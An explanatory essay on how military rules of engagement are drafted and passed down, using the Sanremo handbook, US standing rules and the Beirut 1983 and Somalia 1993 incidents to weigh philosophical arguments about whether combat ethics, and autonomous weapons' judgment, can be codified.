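# Rules of engagement as evidence on whether combat ethics can be codified

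## What rules of engagement are and how they are written

Rules of engagement (ROE) are directives from a government and its commanders that tell a military force when, where, against whom and with what weapons it may use force. They apply to a sentry at a gate, a warship's captain with an unknown boat closing in, and a bomber crew over a city. They are separate from the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law), which is the international law on conduct in war, and the Geneva Conventions do not mention them. According to the textbook chapter *Rules of Engagement*, by an author at the US Military Academy, the first ROE appeared in the 1950s, during the Korean War, and soldiers could at first make little sense of them.

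Some philosophers hold that no finite set of rules, applied mechanically, gives the morally right answer in every case. Armies still write rules about killing and train people on them every day. How far this practice counts against the philosophers' view depends on how much the wording of the rules leaves to the judgment of the person with the weapon.

Governments keep most real ROE secret, but model wording is public. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) contains a menu of rules that any country could use for exercises or operations. Its four drafters, from the British, Canadian, Australian and US forces, left blanks marked "SPECIFY" for users to fill in with a place, a weapon or a group of people.

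### Law, policy and operational need

ROE can be much stricter than the law of armed conflict but never more permissive. The law allows civilian deaths in an attack as long as they are not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Cole and colleagues point out that a commander may go further and ban every attack in which he foresees any harm to civilians, or every attack likely to kill children.

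Governments can make ROE stricter than the law for policy reasons. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter by US Army lawyers in the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), mentions governments that put targets or weapons off limits to influence world opinion or to keep a fight from growing. Policy can also move ROE closer to the legal limit. During the air campaign against Iran in 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reporters that American forces were operating with "maximum authorities" and "No stupid rules of engagement". The New Republic's *Hegseth Makes Shocking Admission on How Iran Strikes Are Operating* presents the remark as proof that he does not care about such rules. The remark is weak evidence of what orders the aircrews carried, since a minister also uses ROE to grant wide authority.

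Rules of engagement also depend on what the commander needs to do the job. Carswell (2014), in *Converting treaties into tactics on military operations*, thinks this need shapes the rules most, within limits set by law and policy. He was the Red Cross's delegate to the US and Canadian forces and a former military lawyer, but he wrote in a personal capacity.

An invented exchange of messages in the Sanremo handbook shows how all of these affect one another. A naval force is enforcing UN sanctions against a country called Alpha. Smugglers use the territorial waters of its neighbour, Bravo, and Bravo's warships harass the force. The commander asks his superior for two new rules. One would let him use force, deadly if necessary, against anyone who uses force to interfere with the mission, and the other would let him enter Bravo's waters to break up the smuggling. The superior grants the first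 but refuses the second because the UN Secretary-General has diplomatic action pending. No captain could have worked out that reason from what he saw at sea, so part of a rule's function is to pass information to people who lack it.

### What the provisions look like

Some provisions permit attacks on people because of who they are. In the US system, once an authorized official declares a force hostile, soldiers may attack its members whatever they are doing, unless they are surrendering or incapacitated by wounds or sickness. The model provision from Cole and colleagues reads: "Attack on declared hostile forces and other military objectives within (SPECIFY area) is permitted."

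Self-defense provisions depend on what people do. Under the US rules, a unit may use force against anyone who commits a hostile act (an attack) or shows hostile intent (a threat of imminent force), regardless of any group they belong to.

Many provisions restrict weapons, methods or places. A drafter can use the Sanremo menu to forbid artillery fire into populated areas when no observer can see where the shells land, to forbid approach within a stated distance of a border, or to require that someone identify each target by eye. Other provisions reserve decisions for a higher rank. In the Alpha example, the force may use disabling fire (shots meant to stop a ship without sinking it) only after the operation's commander activates that rule. Only the multinational commander above him can activate the rule on boarding a ship without its consent.

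A reader of any such list also has to know how to treat actions it does not mention, and the systems differ on this. Cole and colleagues chose a restrictive approach, in which the commander must assume that he has no authority for an unlisted action beyond self-defense. The US standing rules are permissive and let a commander use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it or it belongs to a class that needs approval from above. So if the orders do not mention unobserved artillery fire, an American commander may use it, but a commander under the Sanremo scheme may not. A machine given only the list, with no instruction about how to treat omissions, would get one of the two cases wrong.

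### One rule on its way down

The US rule on self-defense starts in the Standing Rules of Engagement, which apply at all times. Other rules then add to them or tighten them. The Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them; the June 2005 edition was still current when the Army lawyers described it in 2020. At this level the self-defense rule comes with definitions and guidance on the amount of force. When time and circumstances permit, US forces should warn the threatening party and give it a chance to withdraw. The response may be more intense than the attack, but its "nature, duration and scope" should not exceed what the situation requires. The public sees only part of the rule, because the unclassified text omits the appendix on self-defense procedures.

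Combatant commanders, the senior officers who each run US operations in one region of the world, then add rules for the politics and threats of their region. Below them, a task force commander adds rules for the mission. In the Army lawyers' example, a task force commander receives ROE that do not restrict unobserved artillery fire and adds a restriction before passing them on. Each headquarters may tighten the rules it receives but may not loosen them, and it must report any tightening up to the Secretary. Rules for the mission cannot reduce a unit's right to defend itself, but a unit commander may limit his soldiers' right to defend themselves individually while they act as part of the unit. Only the President or the Secretary may extend the right of self-defense to cover foreign troops or foreign civilians.

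The reasons for the rules are also lost as the rules pass down the chain of command. In the Sanremo format, every message that requests or grants a rule includes a paragraph of justification, but troops receive nothing like it. According to the textbook *Rules of Engagement*, junior officers seldom see the full ROE and troops never do. They get a distilled version, often on a pocket-sized card.

US cards vary with the mission, but the Sanremo model card for armed conflict shows roughly what the last step produces. It has nine numbered lines on the front and six on the back. It keeps the guidance on the amount of force fairly well, as an instruction to use no more than is necessary to neutralise the threat, but omits the definitions. The card opens with a statement that nothing in the ROE limits the soldier's right to act in self-defense. However, the same handbook contains a model rule on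 individual self-defense with a blank for exceptions, so a headquarters that filled in the blank would also have to rewrite the card.

The rule on civilian harm loses more. In law, the attacker has to compare expected civilian harm with expected military advantage and give up the attack if the harm would be excessive. The card reduces this to "Minimize incidental injury or death of civilians and collateral damage to civilian objects." A soldier can obey that line by using the smallest weapon available at the quietest hour, and still kill a family for a target whose military value did not justify their deaths. Nothing on the card tells him to consider whether the attack should go ahead at all. This may matter little for a rifleman, who mostly aims at one person at a time, but it matters a good deal for a lieutenant who can call in aircraft.

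The people who write rules of engagement cards know that simple wording can make the guidance less accurate. The Army's *Rules of Engagement* chapter advises using short sentences with one idea each and avoiding qualified language, but concedes that qualifications are often necessary to give the right guidance. It also assumes that soldiers in a crisis will act on their training rather than consult a card.

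### Orders, routines and checklists

In some countries ROE are lawful commands, so a soldier who exceeds them disobeys an order. In others they are guidance. Cole and colleagues allow for both, which is one reason the same sentence can bind two allied units differently.

ROE also differ from a unit's standing orders, which are fixed procedures for routine tasks. The Army lawyers want the safety steps for a weapon in those procedures, not in the ROE. They also want to keep tactics out of the ROE, and would put map lines that coordinate the movement of units in another part of the operations order. ROE do not assign tasks either, so a rule can permit an attack on a bridge without requiring anyone to attack it.

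A targeting checklist, by contrast, is a sequence of questions about one proposed attack. The Sanremo model has eleven steps, nearly all of them yes-or-no questions with an instruction for each answer. Do the ROE or other orders authorize this attack? Is the objective on a no-strike or restricted list? Does it make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and would destroying it bring a definite advantage? If the planner expects harm to civilians, further questions cover whether the ROE permit any such harm, whether another target would bring the same advantage at less risk, and whether the attacker has taken the feasible precautions and, where circumstances permit, given a warning. The tenth step is the legal test of excessive harm. The last permits the attack and requires the attacker to reassess it if circumstances change.

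This has the form of a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. A clerk with the right documents could answer the questions about authority and about the list, and a computer could do it faster. But the clerk could not answer the question about excessive harm, because no document contains the answer.

### Rules, standards and open texture

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes its conditions in advance, with a number, a line or a list, while a standard names a consideration, such as reasonableness, and leaves its application to the case. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow described the distinction as a matter of timing. The content of a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit is settled before anyone drives, whereas under a ban on excessive speed, a driver or a judge decides later what was excessive on that road that night. The speed limit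 takes more work to write because someone has to think the cases through beforehand, and the ban takes more work to use because everyone has to think them through again. Kaplow concluded that rules are worth the extra work where the same situation comes up often.

Rules have their own difficulty because general words have clear cases but also borderline ones, where it is undecided whether the word applies. The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called this open texture and illustrated it with a ban on vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear from the word alone whether a bicycle or a child's electric toy car is one.

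"Do not fire north of this line" is a military rule. Whoever drew the line had already considered the village, border or friendly company on the far side, so the gunner needs only a map and his coordinates to follow it. Army lawyers might classify it as a coordinating instruction, but the Sanremo menu includes ROE that work the same way. The rule doesn't settle every case, since a shell that lands just south of the line may throw fragments north of it, but such cases are few and another sentence can cover them.

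"Use proportionate force" is a standard, and an awkward one, because "proportionate" has two meanings. In self-defense it means no more force than the threat requires. In an attack it means that civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The US standing rules and the Sanremo handbook both warn against confusing the two. A soldier who knows which meaning applies still has to make the comparison himself, with the facts in front of him.

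The same holds for "feasible", the word that sets the standard for precautions in attack. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed Kosovo and Serbia from high altitude, out of reach of surface-to-air missiles, and critics asked whether flying lower would have protected civilians better. Carswell judges that neither side had an irrefutable case. The answer depended on how much extra risk to aircrew was justified for a given reduction in risk to civilians, and the treaty does not specify this.

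A commander can turn a standard into a rule. For example, Cole and colleagues list a ban on attacks expected to kill or injure more than a specified number of people. Under such a ban, someone at a headquarters decides in advance how many casualties a target is worth, and the same limit applies to a truck and a command bunker unless the drafter separates them. Someone else still has to estimate the casualties, and the ban doesn't settle which attacks below the limit are right.

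A provision can also look like a rule but contain a standard. "Declared hostile force" works like an entry in a list when the force is a uniformed army, but many armed groups have no uniforms or membership rolls. The Red Cross has proposed that, for purposes of attack, a person belongs to such a group if he has a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting role in its fighting. Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar, objected that an enemy army's cook is then a lawful target at any time, while the insurgents' cook is a protected civilian except while he takes part in the fighting. The reply, which Carswell endorses, is that the army's cook is also a trained rifleman; a civilian contractor who only cooks for the army keeps his protection, and an insurgent cook who regularly fights loses it. This is reasonable, but the soldier must still judge whether a stranger regularly fights, which he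 can do only with good intelligence.

### Secret texts

ROE for actual operations generally have the same classification as the plan they belong to. The US standing rules are secret apart from some sections, and Army lawyers could not reproduce important parts of them even in a handbook for their own colleagues. Carswell describes how this secrecy affects outsiders. The Red Cross and governments disagree about how imminent a threat must be before soldiers may kill, but the definition of imminence in the ROE is normally classified, so the Red Cross cannot read it. Unclassified texts can also be unavailable. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a new US doctrine on choosing targets, approved in April 2026, that is unclassified but unreleased. The public can get only the 2018 edition.

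This skews the evidence about how ROE work. Outsiders see model rules, soldiers' cards, and the passages that investigators quote after something has gone badly wrong. A patrol that holds its fire because of a well-written rule seldom prompts an inquiry. When an inquiry blames a soldier's judgment or a confusing order, readers often have to trust the finding because they cannot compare the full text of the rule with what the soldier did.

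## The claim that combat ethics cannot be codified

Philosophers had long argued about moral rules when, in the 2010s, campaigners began to press for a ban on autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Many objections to them concerned faults that engineers might one day fix, such as poor target recognition. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted an objection that no engineering could remove. They based it on the claim that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a list of rules.

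### The argument

The legal scholar John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, sets out the argument like this:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, which means that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore no machine can exercise moral judgment.

The just war tradition, the body of thought about when states may go to war and how they may fight, treats soldiers as moral agents, who can act on moral reasons and answer for what they do. On this view, a weapon that chooses its own targets but cannot exercise moral judgment does a job that belongs to moral agents.

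Philosophers call the premise about morality the anti-codifiability thesis. It is the view that there is no complete code, meaning a finite set of rules that would settle every case correctly if people applied it mechanically.

### Why moral judgment might resist a code

Most people who defend the thesis quote a passage from McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). McDowell begins with a kind person, someone who reliably acts kindly when the situation calls for it, and for that reason. The rule "Pay attention to other people's feelings" is not enough to guide this person, because an action that upsets someone is sometimes still right because someone else has a right to it. A kind person must therefore also notice rights, and see whether feelings or rights matter in the situation. Any number of considerations can occur together in this way, so McDowell concludes that kindness, fairness and the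 other virtues are aspects of a single ability to recognize what a situation requires. He compares this ability to perception.

McDowell finds it "quite implausible" that any adult's moral outlook could be written down as general principles from which, given the facts of a case, one could deduce what to do. However carefully someone drew up the rules, there would be cases in which applying them mechanically struck him as wrong. He need not have changed his mind, because no formula had captured his view. A military drafter might forbid fire into a village, then add an exception for a gunman who is shooting the villagers, then a further exception if the gunman is holding a child in front of him. If McDowell is right, the list of exceptions would never be complete.

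McDowell also denies that a good person reaches his judgment by weighing reasons. When courage requires him to stay, he does not see the danger to his life as a reason to run, even an outweighed one. If McDowell is right, a code that gave each consideration a weight and added them up would misdescribe good judgment even where it got the answer right. But this part of his view fits the law of armed conflict badly. The legal test of excessive harm is a weighing test, and an attacker who decides to go ahead should still count the civilian deaths as a reason against attacking.

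McDowell blames resistance to his claim on a prejudice about rationality. The prejudice is that rationality requires consistency, and that anyone who acts consistently must be following a principle he could state. McDowell challenges this with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A man told to "Add 2" continues the series correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, and cannot be brought to see a mistake. His earlier answers did not rule this out, because any finite run of answers is compatible with more than one way of continuing. So even when a formula exists, understanding it is not a mental mechanism that guarantees the next step.

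This argument removes one reason for thinking that there must be a code behind a consistent moral outlook. It does not show that there is no code, since "Add 2" is itself a code, and a pocket calculator applies it correctly past 1000. McDowell's case still depends on his claim that the exceptions to any such code would never run out, which he offers mainly as something any unprejudiced reader should find plausible.

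The lecture handout *Virtue and reason III* (2019) summarizes his further argument from hard cases. Two people discussing a dilemma may run out of reasons, until one can only say that the other doesn't see it. If a code settled every case, they would be stuck only because they weren't clever enough to work out the answer, and the dilemma would not really be hard. An opponent could reply that some arithmetic problems are very hard even though the rules of arithmetic settle them.

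Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, goes further than McDowell. Particularists hold that good judgment does not depend on general principles, because a feature that counts in favor of an action in one case can count against it in another. Warnings before an attack may be an example. A warning normally makes an attack more acceptable because civilians can leave, but it makes things worse if the enemy responds by forcing them back into the building. The philosopher David McNaughton, whom Purves and colleagues also cite, called moral principles "at best useless, and at worst a hindrance". That seems too strong for war, since it is hard to think of a case where the fact that someone is a child with no part in the fighting counts in favor of killing him.

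### Rules that need judgment to apply

A reader can reject particularism and still accept much of the argument. Purves and colleagues point out that philosophers who believe in moral rules also think people need judgment to use them. Brad Hooker, for example, defends rule-consequentialism, roughly the view that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, but he accepts that working out whether a rule applies can take "sensitivity, imagination, interpretation, and judgment". John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought human affairs were too complicated for rules of conduct without exceptions. W.D. Ross, who believed in several basic duties, thought a person whose duties conflict can only study the situation until he reaches a considered opinion.

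Hooker and McDowell identify different problems with rules, and military rules can have either. For Hooker, the rules may be correct, and the difficulty is seeing what falls under them. A sentry ordered to fire only at armed attackers faces this difficulty when a figure in the dark is carrying something long. McDowell argues that someone can apply a rule correctly and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a gunner is ordered not to fire north of a line, and a machine gun just north of it is killing refugees on a road. He may be wrong to obey the order even though he understands it perfectly.

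In *A Case for 'Killer Robots'*, Arandjelović offers another explanation for why nobody has codified combat ethics. He thinks people's moral judgments resist codification because people contradict themselves and one another, and that critics who hold this against machines are asking more of machines than of soldiers. He may be right about the double standard, but anyone who wants to build a machine that judges well still has to decide which of the conflicting judgments it should reproduce.

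Arandjelović also separates a strong form of the thesis, that no set of rules could capture combat ethics, from a weak form, that the rules would be too complex to be practicable. If the weak form is true, a soldier's card cannot codify combat ethics. Complexity is a smaller obstacle for a computer, which can store millions of rules, though someone would still have to write them or produce them another way.

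### Whether a machine needs a code

Danaher finds the anti-codifiability thesis plausible but "certainly wouldn't bet [his] life on it". He objects mainly to the premise about machines, which he says Purves and colleagues hardly defend. They rely on Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of artificial intelligence, who argued that a computer must work from a discrete list of instructions and that no such list could replicate people's tacit knowledge. Danaher replies that programmers can use machine learning instead. They give the machine a large set of sample cases and a method for finding statistical patterns, and it infers principles that nobody has articulated. He also mentions emulating a human brain in silicon, which would not require anyone to state principles but is much further off.

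The objection brings out two meanings of "codifiable". Moral judgment is codifiable in the narrow sense if a person could write out its principles, and in the wide sense if some computation would give the same answers, even if no one could put that computation into words. McDowell argues against codes in the narrow sense, since he means principles that someone could formulate and reason from deductively. But a machine needs a code only in the wide sense. The argument's defenders would therefore have to show that no computation could match good moral judgment, and neither McDowell's exceptions nor Dancy's reversals show that.

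Arandjelović goes to the opposite extreme, asking what interpretation could be if not mechanical, since the brain obeys the laws of physics. This argument is too quick, because engineers may be unable to copy a process they know is physical. Still, it makes it hard to treat the word "mechanical" as settling the matter.

Purves and colleagues also suggest that moral judgment might require consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to revise one's principles and intuitions in light of each other. They don't choose between these, but they think a programmed machine can have none of them. This may be true, but it is an argument about minds, and someone could accept it while believing that a complete moral code exists.

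Learning from examples has its own problem, which the man who wrote 1004 illustrates. A system may agree with its instructors on ten thousand sample cases and disagree on the next, and the instructors have no written principle they could have checked beforehand. Soldiers pose the same problem, since instructors see each of them in a limited number of exercises. But a sergeant can usually assume that a recruit arrives with ordinary human reactions, and an engineer cannot assume this of a network. Bain (2026) notes in *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks* that no existing weapon constructs its own ethical framework.

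### Whether a weapon needs moral judgment

George Lucas, a philosopher who has taught at the US Naval Academy, thinks this debate is largely beside the point. In *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* (2013), he writes, "We neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical." He wants them to be safe and reliable, with programming that conforms to the law of armed conflict and to ROE. To show this, they would have to pass what he calls the Arkin test, after the roboticist Ronald Arkin, which requires a machine to do at least as well as people who perform similar tasks in similar circumstances. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the Blog of the APA, quotes another passage in which Lucas says that morality and legality belong to "the system as a whole", including people.

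Whether a machine can conform to a rule without anything like moral judgment depends on the rule. It can if the rule is a line on a map. But a weapon that conforms to the ban on excessive civilian harm must either weigh the expected harm against the military advantage or leave that to a person. The Arkin test requires no ethical code because it compares a machine's performance with that of human soldiers, but someone still has to score the performance. Anyone can count the shells that landed on the wrong side of a line, whereas officers who score attacks for excessive harm have to make the contested judgment themselves, and they may disagree.

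Another philosopher, Duncan MacIntosh, defends rules more directly. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016), he holds that much of the most important part of moral and legal life is the attempt to discipline ourselves to rules. He argues that people apply rules under pressure and are biased, tired and weak-willed, whereas programmers can work at leisure and have others check for mistakes. He adds that no one in an army has to master the whole of morality, since privates, corporals and commanders-in-chief have different responsibilities. A robot would likewise need only the part that applies to its role. ROE already divide responsibilities this way when they reserve a decision for a higher rank.

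MacIntosh sees that his proposal depends on what law is. On what he calls the rote conception, law is the literal application of unambiguous rules. On the deliberation conception, people argue about what the rules mean and whether they apply, and the rules are always open to dispute. He concedes that machines might then handle only the parts of law that come close to unambiguous rules, such as parking enforcement. Even on the rote conception, he thinks a robot might have to be able to decide whether to comply, because knowing what law is includes knowing that one should sometimes break it. This brings him close to McDowell, since if it is sometimes right to break a rule, someone who always applies it mechanically will sometimes act wrongly.

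### The limits that Purves and colleagues accept

A weapon without moral judgment might wrongly kill fewer people than a soldier who has it. Purves and colleagues distinguish between mistakes about the facts, mistakes in carrying out a decision, and moral mistakes, and they accept that machines may make fewer of the first two kinds. In Danaher's hypothetical example, a soldier with sound moral judgment is slow and picks the wrong target 20 percent of the time, while a machine with no moral judgment does so 5 percent of the time. It would be hard to justify the soldier's mistakes to the people he would kill by pointing to his moral understanding.

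Purves and colleagues reply that killing in war requires acting for the right reasons. They imagine a sociopath who joins an army with a just cause. He keeps to the rules on civilians and proportionality because he likes following orders, but he never sees the harm he does as a reason against doing it. Anyone who objects to sending him to war, they argue, should object to autonomous weapons too. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, replies that driverless cars may also have to make life-and-death decisions without moral reasons, so the objection would count against them as well. Purves and Jenkins, one of those colleagues, later raised another difficulty with Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They observe that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either, which would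 favor the machine if most soldiers killed from evil motives.

Purves and colleagues think their objections always count against using autonomous weapons for life-and-death decisions, however good the technology becomes, but they do not claim that the objections justify an absolute ban. Other considerations can outweigh them, such as the machines behaving significantly better than soldiers. They give the example of a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians. Unlike an ordinary mine, it would choose whom to kill, and would do so without the right reasons, but it would be better at sparing civilians. So even though the objections are supposed to hold in all possible worlds, the practical decision still depends heavily on how well particular weapons work.

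### Complete codes and limiting rules

A complete code would settle every case. Limiting rules, such as "Do not kill prisoners", forbid some acts without settling which of the remaining acts is right. A patrol that obeys this rule may still have to decide, at night and with no one to spare as a guard, whether to take its prisoners along or let them go.

The anti-codifiability thesis rules out a complete code but is compatible with rules that set limits. McDowell, following Aristotle, says that the best generalizations about conduct hold only for the most part, so he might expect even the rule about prisoners to have an exception somewhere. An army can still have good reason to enforce that rule without exceptions, because frightened and angry soldiers who are allowed to look for exceptions will see many where none exist, and those mistakes may do far more harm than following the rule in the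 rare case where it is wrong.

Much of what militaries want from autonomous weapons also requires less than a complete code. The philosopher Susanne Burri, whom Arandjelović quotes, argues that a weapon does not have to be capable of sophisticated moral deliberation. A conscientious commander can limit its use to situations where he can identify sufficient conditions for killing to be permissible. He might, for example, release it over a stretch of sea that contains only enemy warships. This requires more of a rule than a ban does, since the commander needs to know that everything the weapon may attack there is a legitimate target. But he does not need to say what would be right anywhere else.

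Robert Sparrow, a leading critic of these weapons, accepts in *Robots and Respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* gives air combat against a major power as an example of a domain where drones could keep to the law. Under Burri's condition, the commander must still decide that the area is suitable and notice when it stops being so, for example because a fishing fleet has sailed into it an hour after he released the weapon.

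### What rules of engagement can prove

Armies' daily use of rules does not show that a complete code exists. The rules contain standards such as "proportionate" and "feasible", they often permit an attack but leave open whether to make it, and armies count on trained people to fill the gaps. Some rules are not meant to settle whether a particular shot is ethical. In Afghanistan in 2009, for example, commanders restricted force partly for strategic reasons.

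The failure of one rule does not show that limiting rules fail in general. The drafter may have chosen bad wording, or the soldier may never have learned the rule. A good rule can also give a bad result on one occasion and still do better over a year than leaving each decision to the person on the spot. Judging whether it did better would require knowing how many wrongful killings it prevented.

No single incident could prove the anti-codifiability thesis either, because it is a claim about every possible set of rules. After each failure the drafters can add an exception, and defenders of codification can say that the rules are getting closer to an adequate code. An incident supports McDowell most clearly when the rule was carefully written, the soldier applied it correctly, and the result was still plainly wrong. If the soldier could not tell whether the rule applied, the incident fits Hooker's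 point about judgment better. A long series of amendments that each fixed one failure and caused another would be stronger evidence for McDowell than any one disaster.

Five questions help to tell these situations apart:

1. What did the rule say? The answer may differ between the original order and the soldier's card.
2. What did the rule leave open? The difference between a rule and a standard matters most here.
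3. Who judged? It may have been a private at a gate or a pilot. It may also have been a staff officer who settled the question weeks earlier by drawing a line or setting a number.
4. What happened? The answer has to cover the harm that people did by firing and the harm that they allowed by holding fire. It also has to separate bad judgment from good judgment on false information.
5. Could a machine have applied the rule? This depends partly on whether a machine with the correct facts could have worked out the answer, and partly on whether it could have got the facts. MacIntosh thinks that perception is the harder thing to automate. A computer with the right coordinates can easily check whether a man is north of a line, but it may have much more trouble telling whether he is carrying a rifle or a shovel.

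## Beirut 1983 and Somalia 1993: rules on a soldier's card

On the morning of 23 October 1983, a suicide bomber drove a truck into the headquarters of a US Marine battalion at Beirut airport and killed 241 American service members. None of the sentries fired at him. On 14 February 1993, an American soldier in Somalia shot and killed an unarmed man who was running away. The Americans in both places had written ROE. Martins, an Army lawyer, used the two cases in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (1994) to argue that the US Army relied too much on written texts to control when soldiers shoot. He proposed four short rules that soldiers would learn by practice.

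### Two cards in Beirut

The marines had arrived in September 1982 as part of a multinational force. Their mission was "presence", which meant supporting the Lebanese government by being visible and staying neutral between the country's factions. They could use force only in self-defense, and their ROE defined a hostile act as the firing or release of a weapon at them or at troops working with them. The DOD Commission (1983), which conducted the official inquiry, thought these rules suited the conditions of 1982, when most factions in Beirut accepted the marines.

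In April 1983 a bomb destroyed the US embassy in Beirut. The American command in Europe then wrote new rules for the marines who guarded the embassy's temporary offices. Any attempt by a person or vehicle to breach a barrier or roadblock now counted as a hostile act, so a guard could shoot without waiting for an explosion. The embassy guards carried these rules on a Blue Card, while the marines at the airport got a White Card that had no rules about barriers or vehicles. The U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in Lebanon, 1982-1984* reproduces the card that marines at the airport carried in February, before the bombing. The ten rules on that card match the White Card's almost line for line.

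Under the White Card, a marine on duty kept a loaded magazine in his rifle but no round in the chamber. He could chamber a round only on an officer's order or in immediate self-defense. He had to call on local forces to help defend him, use the minimum force necessary, and return fire only at a distinct target.

The sentries nearest the headquarters could not follow the first line of this card. Their commander had forbidden magazines in rifles at four of the guard posts because he worried that an accidental shot might hit a civilian. Each sentry there carried six magazines in his pouches.

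The truck broke through a barbed-wire barrier at more than 35 miles an hour and passed between Posts 6 and 7. The sentry on Post 7 immediately suspected a bomb. He put a magazine in his rifle, chambered a round and took aim, but by then the truck was inside the building. The sentry on Post 5 also understood what the truck was for but had no time to act. According to the DOD Commission, the road was about 330 feet from the building, which a truck at that speed covers in under seven seconds.

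### The mind-set finding

The DOD Commission concluded that the mission, the original rules of engagement and the two cards "contributed to a mind-set that detracted from the readiness" of the force. The airport rules stressed firing only if fired upon. The embassy guards' stronger card also suggested to the marines at the airport that terrorists were less of a danger there, and marines who had served in both places confirmed this in interviews.

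This mind-set is easier to see in the commanders than in the sentries. The men who saw the truck coming recognized an attack within seconds, though Martins calls the sentries' response hesitant. An empty rifle delayed the sentry on Post 7 more than any doubt about his authority did. The commanders had ordered the rifles empty, housed about 350 people in one building and put no antitank weapons at the guard posts. A faster shot might not have saved many lives. The bomb had the force of more than 12,000 pounds of TNT, and the inquiry believed it would probably have caused major damage and significant casualties even if it had exploded on the road. Martins accepts this, and says it would be wrong to conclude that better ROE would have prevented the tragedy.

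The marines and their superiors also disagreed about what the rules allowed. Within a day of the bombing, the commanders on the spot asked for permission to fire on vehicles that sped toward their positions and ignored signals to stop. The European command replied that the existing self-defense rules already allowed this. In September, officials in Washington had used the same rules to justify naval gunfire in support of the Lebanese army, which was fighting for high ground overlooking the airport. The marines at the airport took "self-defense" more narrowly, to mean that they had to wait for someone to shoot at them.

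Some marines had to do more than the card required before they could shoot back. In The American Legion's *They Came in Peace*, veterans recall that a unit under fire had to identify the source, report it by radio and request permission to return fire. To get around this, one recalls, "We started to make sure our radios didn't work", which let the senior marine on the spot decide whether to return fire.

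A machine could have applied the embassy rule, using a sensor on the wire to detect the truck and an automatic gun that could have fired before any sentry had loaded. Under the airport's definition of a hostile act, the same machine would not have fired before the explosion. Beirut is therefore poor evidence for McDowell's view that the exceptions to any code are endless, since the embassy guards' card already had a rule that covered the truck. At a busy airport, that rule could have led guards to shoot a lost driver, or one with failing brakes, who hit the wire. But it permitted a guard to fire without obliging him to, so he could still spare such a driver if he recognized one in time.

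### A warning shot in Somalia

Specialist James Mowris's military police platoon was searching a Somali village for weapons during an operation to protect famine relief from armed bands. The platoon leader saw two men running between the buildings of an abandoned military compound and ordered his soldiers to chase them. During the chase, the platoon leader and a sergeant fired into the air to make the men stop. Mowris followed one of the men into some bushes and fired what he later called a warning shot into the dirt. The man, Osman Asir, died.

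In April, newspapers reported that Mowris faced a manslaughter charge. On 1 July 1993 a court-martial convicted him of a lesser crime, negligent homicide. At sentencing, the panel (the military jury) also criticized his superiors, finding that the ROE "were not clearly stated to the soldiers" and that the platoon leader and squad leader had been negligent in firing warning shots at civilians who were suspect only because they ran. The commander who had convened the trial later set the conviction aside.

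The written rule was clearer than the panel's remark suggests. The division's ROE, five typed pages long, listed warning shots among the steps short of deadly force, after an order to disperse and a show of force, and required soldiers to aim them so that they harmed no one. The last step was to consider deadly force if the opposing force did not abandon its hostile intent, so the drafters evidently had in mind people who threatened the soldiers. Nothing suggests that Asir was threatening anyone.

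But the platoon hardly knew this text. The platoon leader testified that nobody had briefed him in depth, that the rules were vague, and that if he didn't understand them, his soldiers surely didn't either. A staff sergeant could not remember anyone discussing warning shots until after the death. If Mowris's account is true, he fired a warning shot as he had just seen two superiors do, but he pointed the muzzle down.

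This case does not help McDowell much either, because a soldier who knew the rule and applied it correctly would not have fired. A machine with the same five pages would have had to classify running away from soldiers as hostile intent or not, and it would have done so correctly only if its designers had thought about people who run because they are frightened.

### Rules as legislation

Martins traces both failures to what he calls the legislative model, in which commanders and their lawyers treat ROE as governments treat laws. They publish a text, expect soldiers to consult and interpret it, and sometimes prosecute those who break it. He grants that the model has advantages, since a commander can always write a rule, rules help a group coordinate, and a new rule can address the particular features of a new crisis.

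One difficulty with rules of engagement is how they are drafted. Commanders have many reasons to add rules and few to remove them, so rules pile up, and soldiers may not know which ones still apply under a new commander. Different headquarters also write the same rule differently. Martins compares the self-defense rules of four Army units. The 10th Mountain Division's rules, which applied to Mowris, allowed deadly force if there was "a clear demonstration of hostile intent". The 75th Ranger Regiment's rules mentioned returning fire but not hostile intent. A Ranger who took his rules literally would wait for the first shot, even if a 10th Mountain soldier beside him could already fire.

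Soldiers then have to interpret what they are given. In Martins's example, a business executive with a tax question can read the regulations, consult a lawyer and look up court decisions before he files. An infantryman has nobody to ask. At the time, the Army had no lawyers readily available below brigade level, and the most junior commander with a staff led a battalion. Martins contrasts the infantryman with a Navy captain who has a lawyer on the bridge. W. Hays Parks, an Army adviser on the law of war who read a draft, thought Martins had overstated this contrast. Parks wrote that frigate captains often work without a lawyer and may have to decide as fast as a rifleman, and that neither can know what the opposing shooter is thinking. If Parks is right, infantrymen are not the only people who need Martins's remedy. Martins also thought much of his argument could apply to ships and aircraft.

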